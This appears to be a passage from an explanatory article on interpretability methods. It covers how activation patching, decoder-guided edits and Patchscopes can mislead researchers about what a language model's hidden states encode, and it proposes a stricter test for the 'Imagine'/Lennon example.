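An edit can also fail to change the answer even when the decoder was right and the model uses the concept. The model may have a second copy elsewhere, or later layers may compensate through the self-repair described earlier. Patching usually changes one state at a time, and Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes components are somewhat independent. If the states at "Imagine" and "is" both encode Lennon, removing him from only one might leave the answer unchanged. Removing him from both would be a better test, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of states.

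Edits guided by a decoder also miss information that the decoder misses. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue text with regular line breaks, which requires keeping track of line length. The Jacobian lens showed no numbers in the hidden states, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those in the sixties did not move the breaks. When they asked Claude for the line length, numbers appeared in the readings and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently tracked length in both cases, but in the first case the researchers could not read or edit that information with the lens.

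### Errors that Patchscopes and interventions share

Patchscopes is a form of activation patching that uses a different prompt in the second run. Editing a hidden state while the model runs on the original prompt avoids only some of Patchscopes' errors.

| Source of error | Does an edit in the original prompt catch it? |
|---|---|
| The concept is present but unused | Yes, if removing it has no effect and no backup takes over |
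| Projection gives a direction the wrong label | Often, because the edit has an unexpected effect |
| Projection cannot decode an early state | Yes, with whole-state patching |
| Patchscopes copies words from the inspection prompt | Yes, because there is no inspection prompt |
| Later layers add knowledge | Not by itself |
| The changed state is unnatural | No |
| Researchers try many settings and count any success | No |

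For two-hop questions, the most important problem that editing a hidden state shares with Patchscopes is that later layers may add knowledge the original state didn't contain. Inserting Bowie at "Imagine" may lead later layers to retrieve his wife, just as inserting Lennon into an inspection prompt may lead them to retrieve Ono. Neither result shows that the original state already contained a spouse. Comparing edits of the intermediate concept and the answer at different layers helps to distinguish information already in the state from information retrieved later, but a single successful edit does not. Back-patching has the same limitation.

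A stricter test of the Lennon reading would fix the layer in advance and compare three changes to the hidden state at "Imagine". The first swaps Lennon for another performer, the second swaps two performers whom neither decoder found, and the third replaces the whole state with one from the other performer's song. If the reading is right, the first change should alter the answer far more often than the second. If the first also had a larger effect than the third, the excess would probably come from the edit and not from the way the model normally answers.
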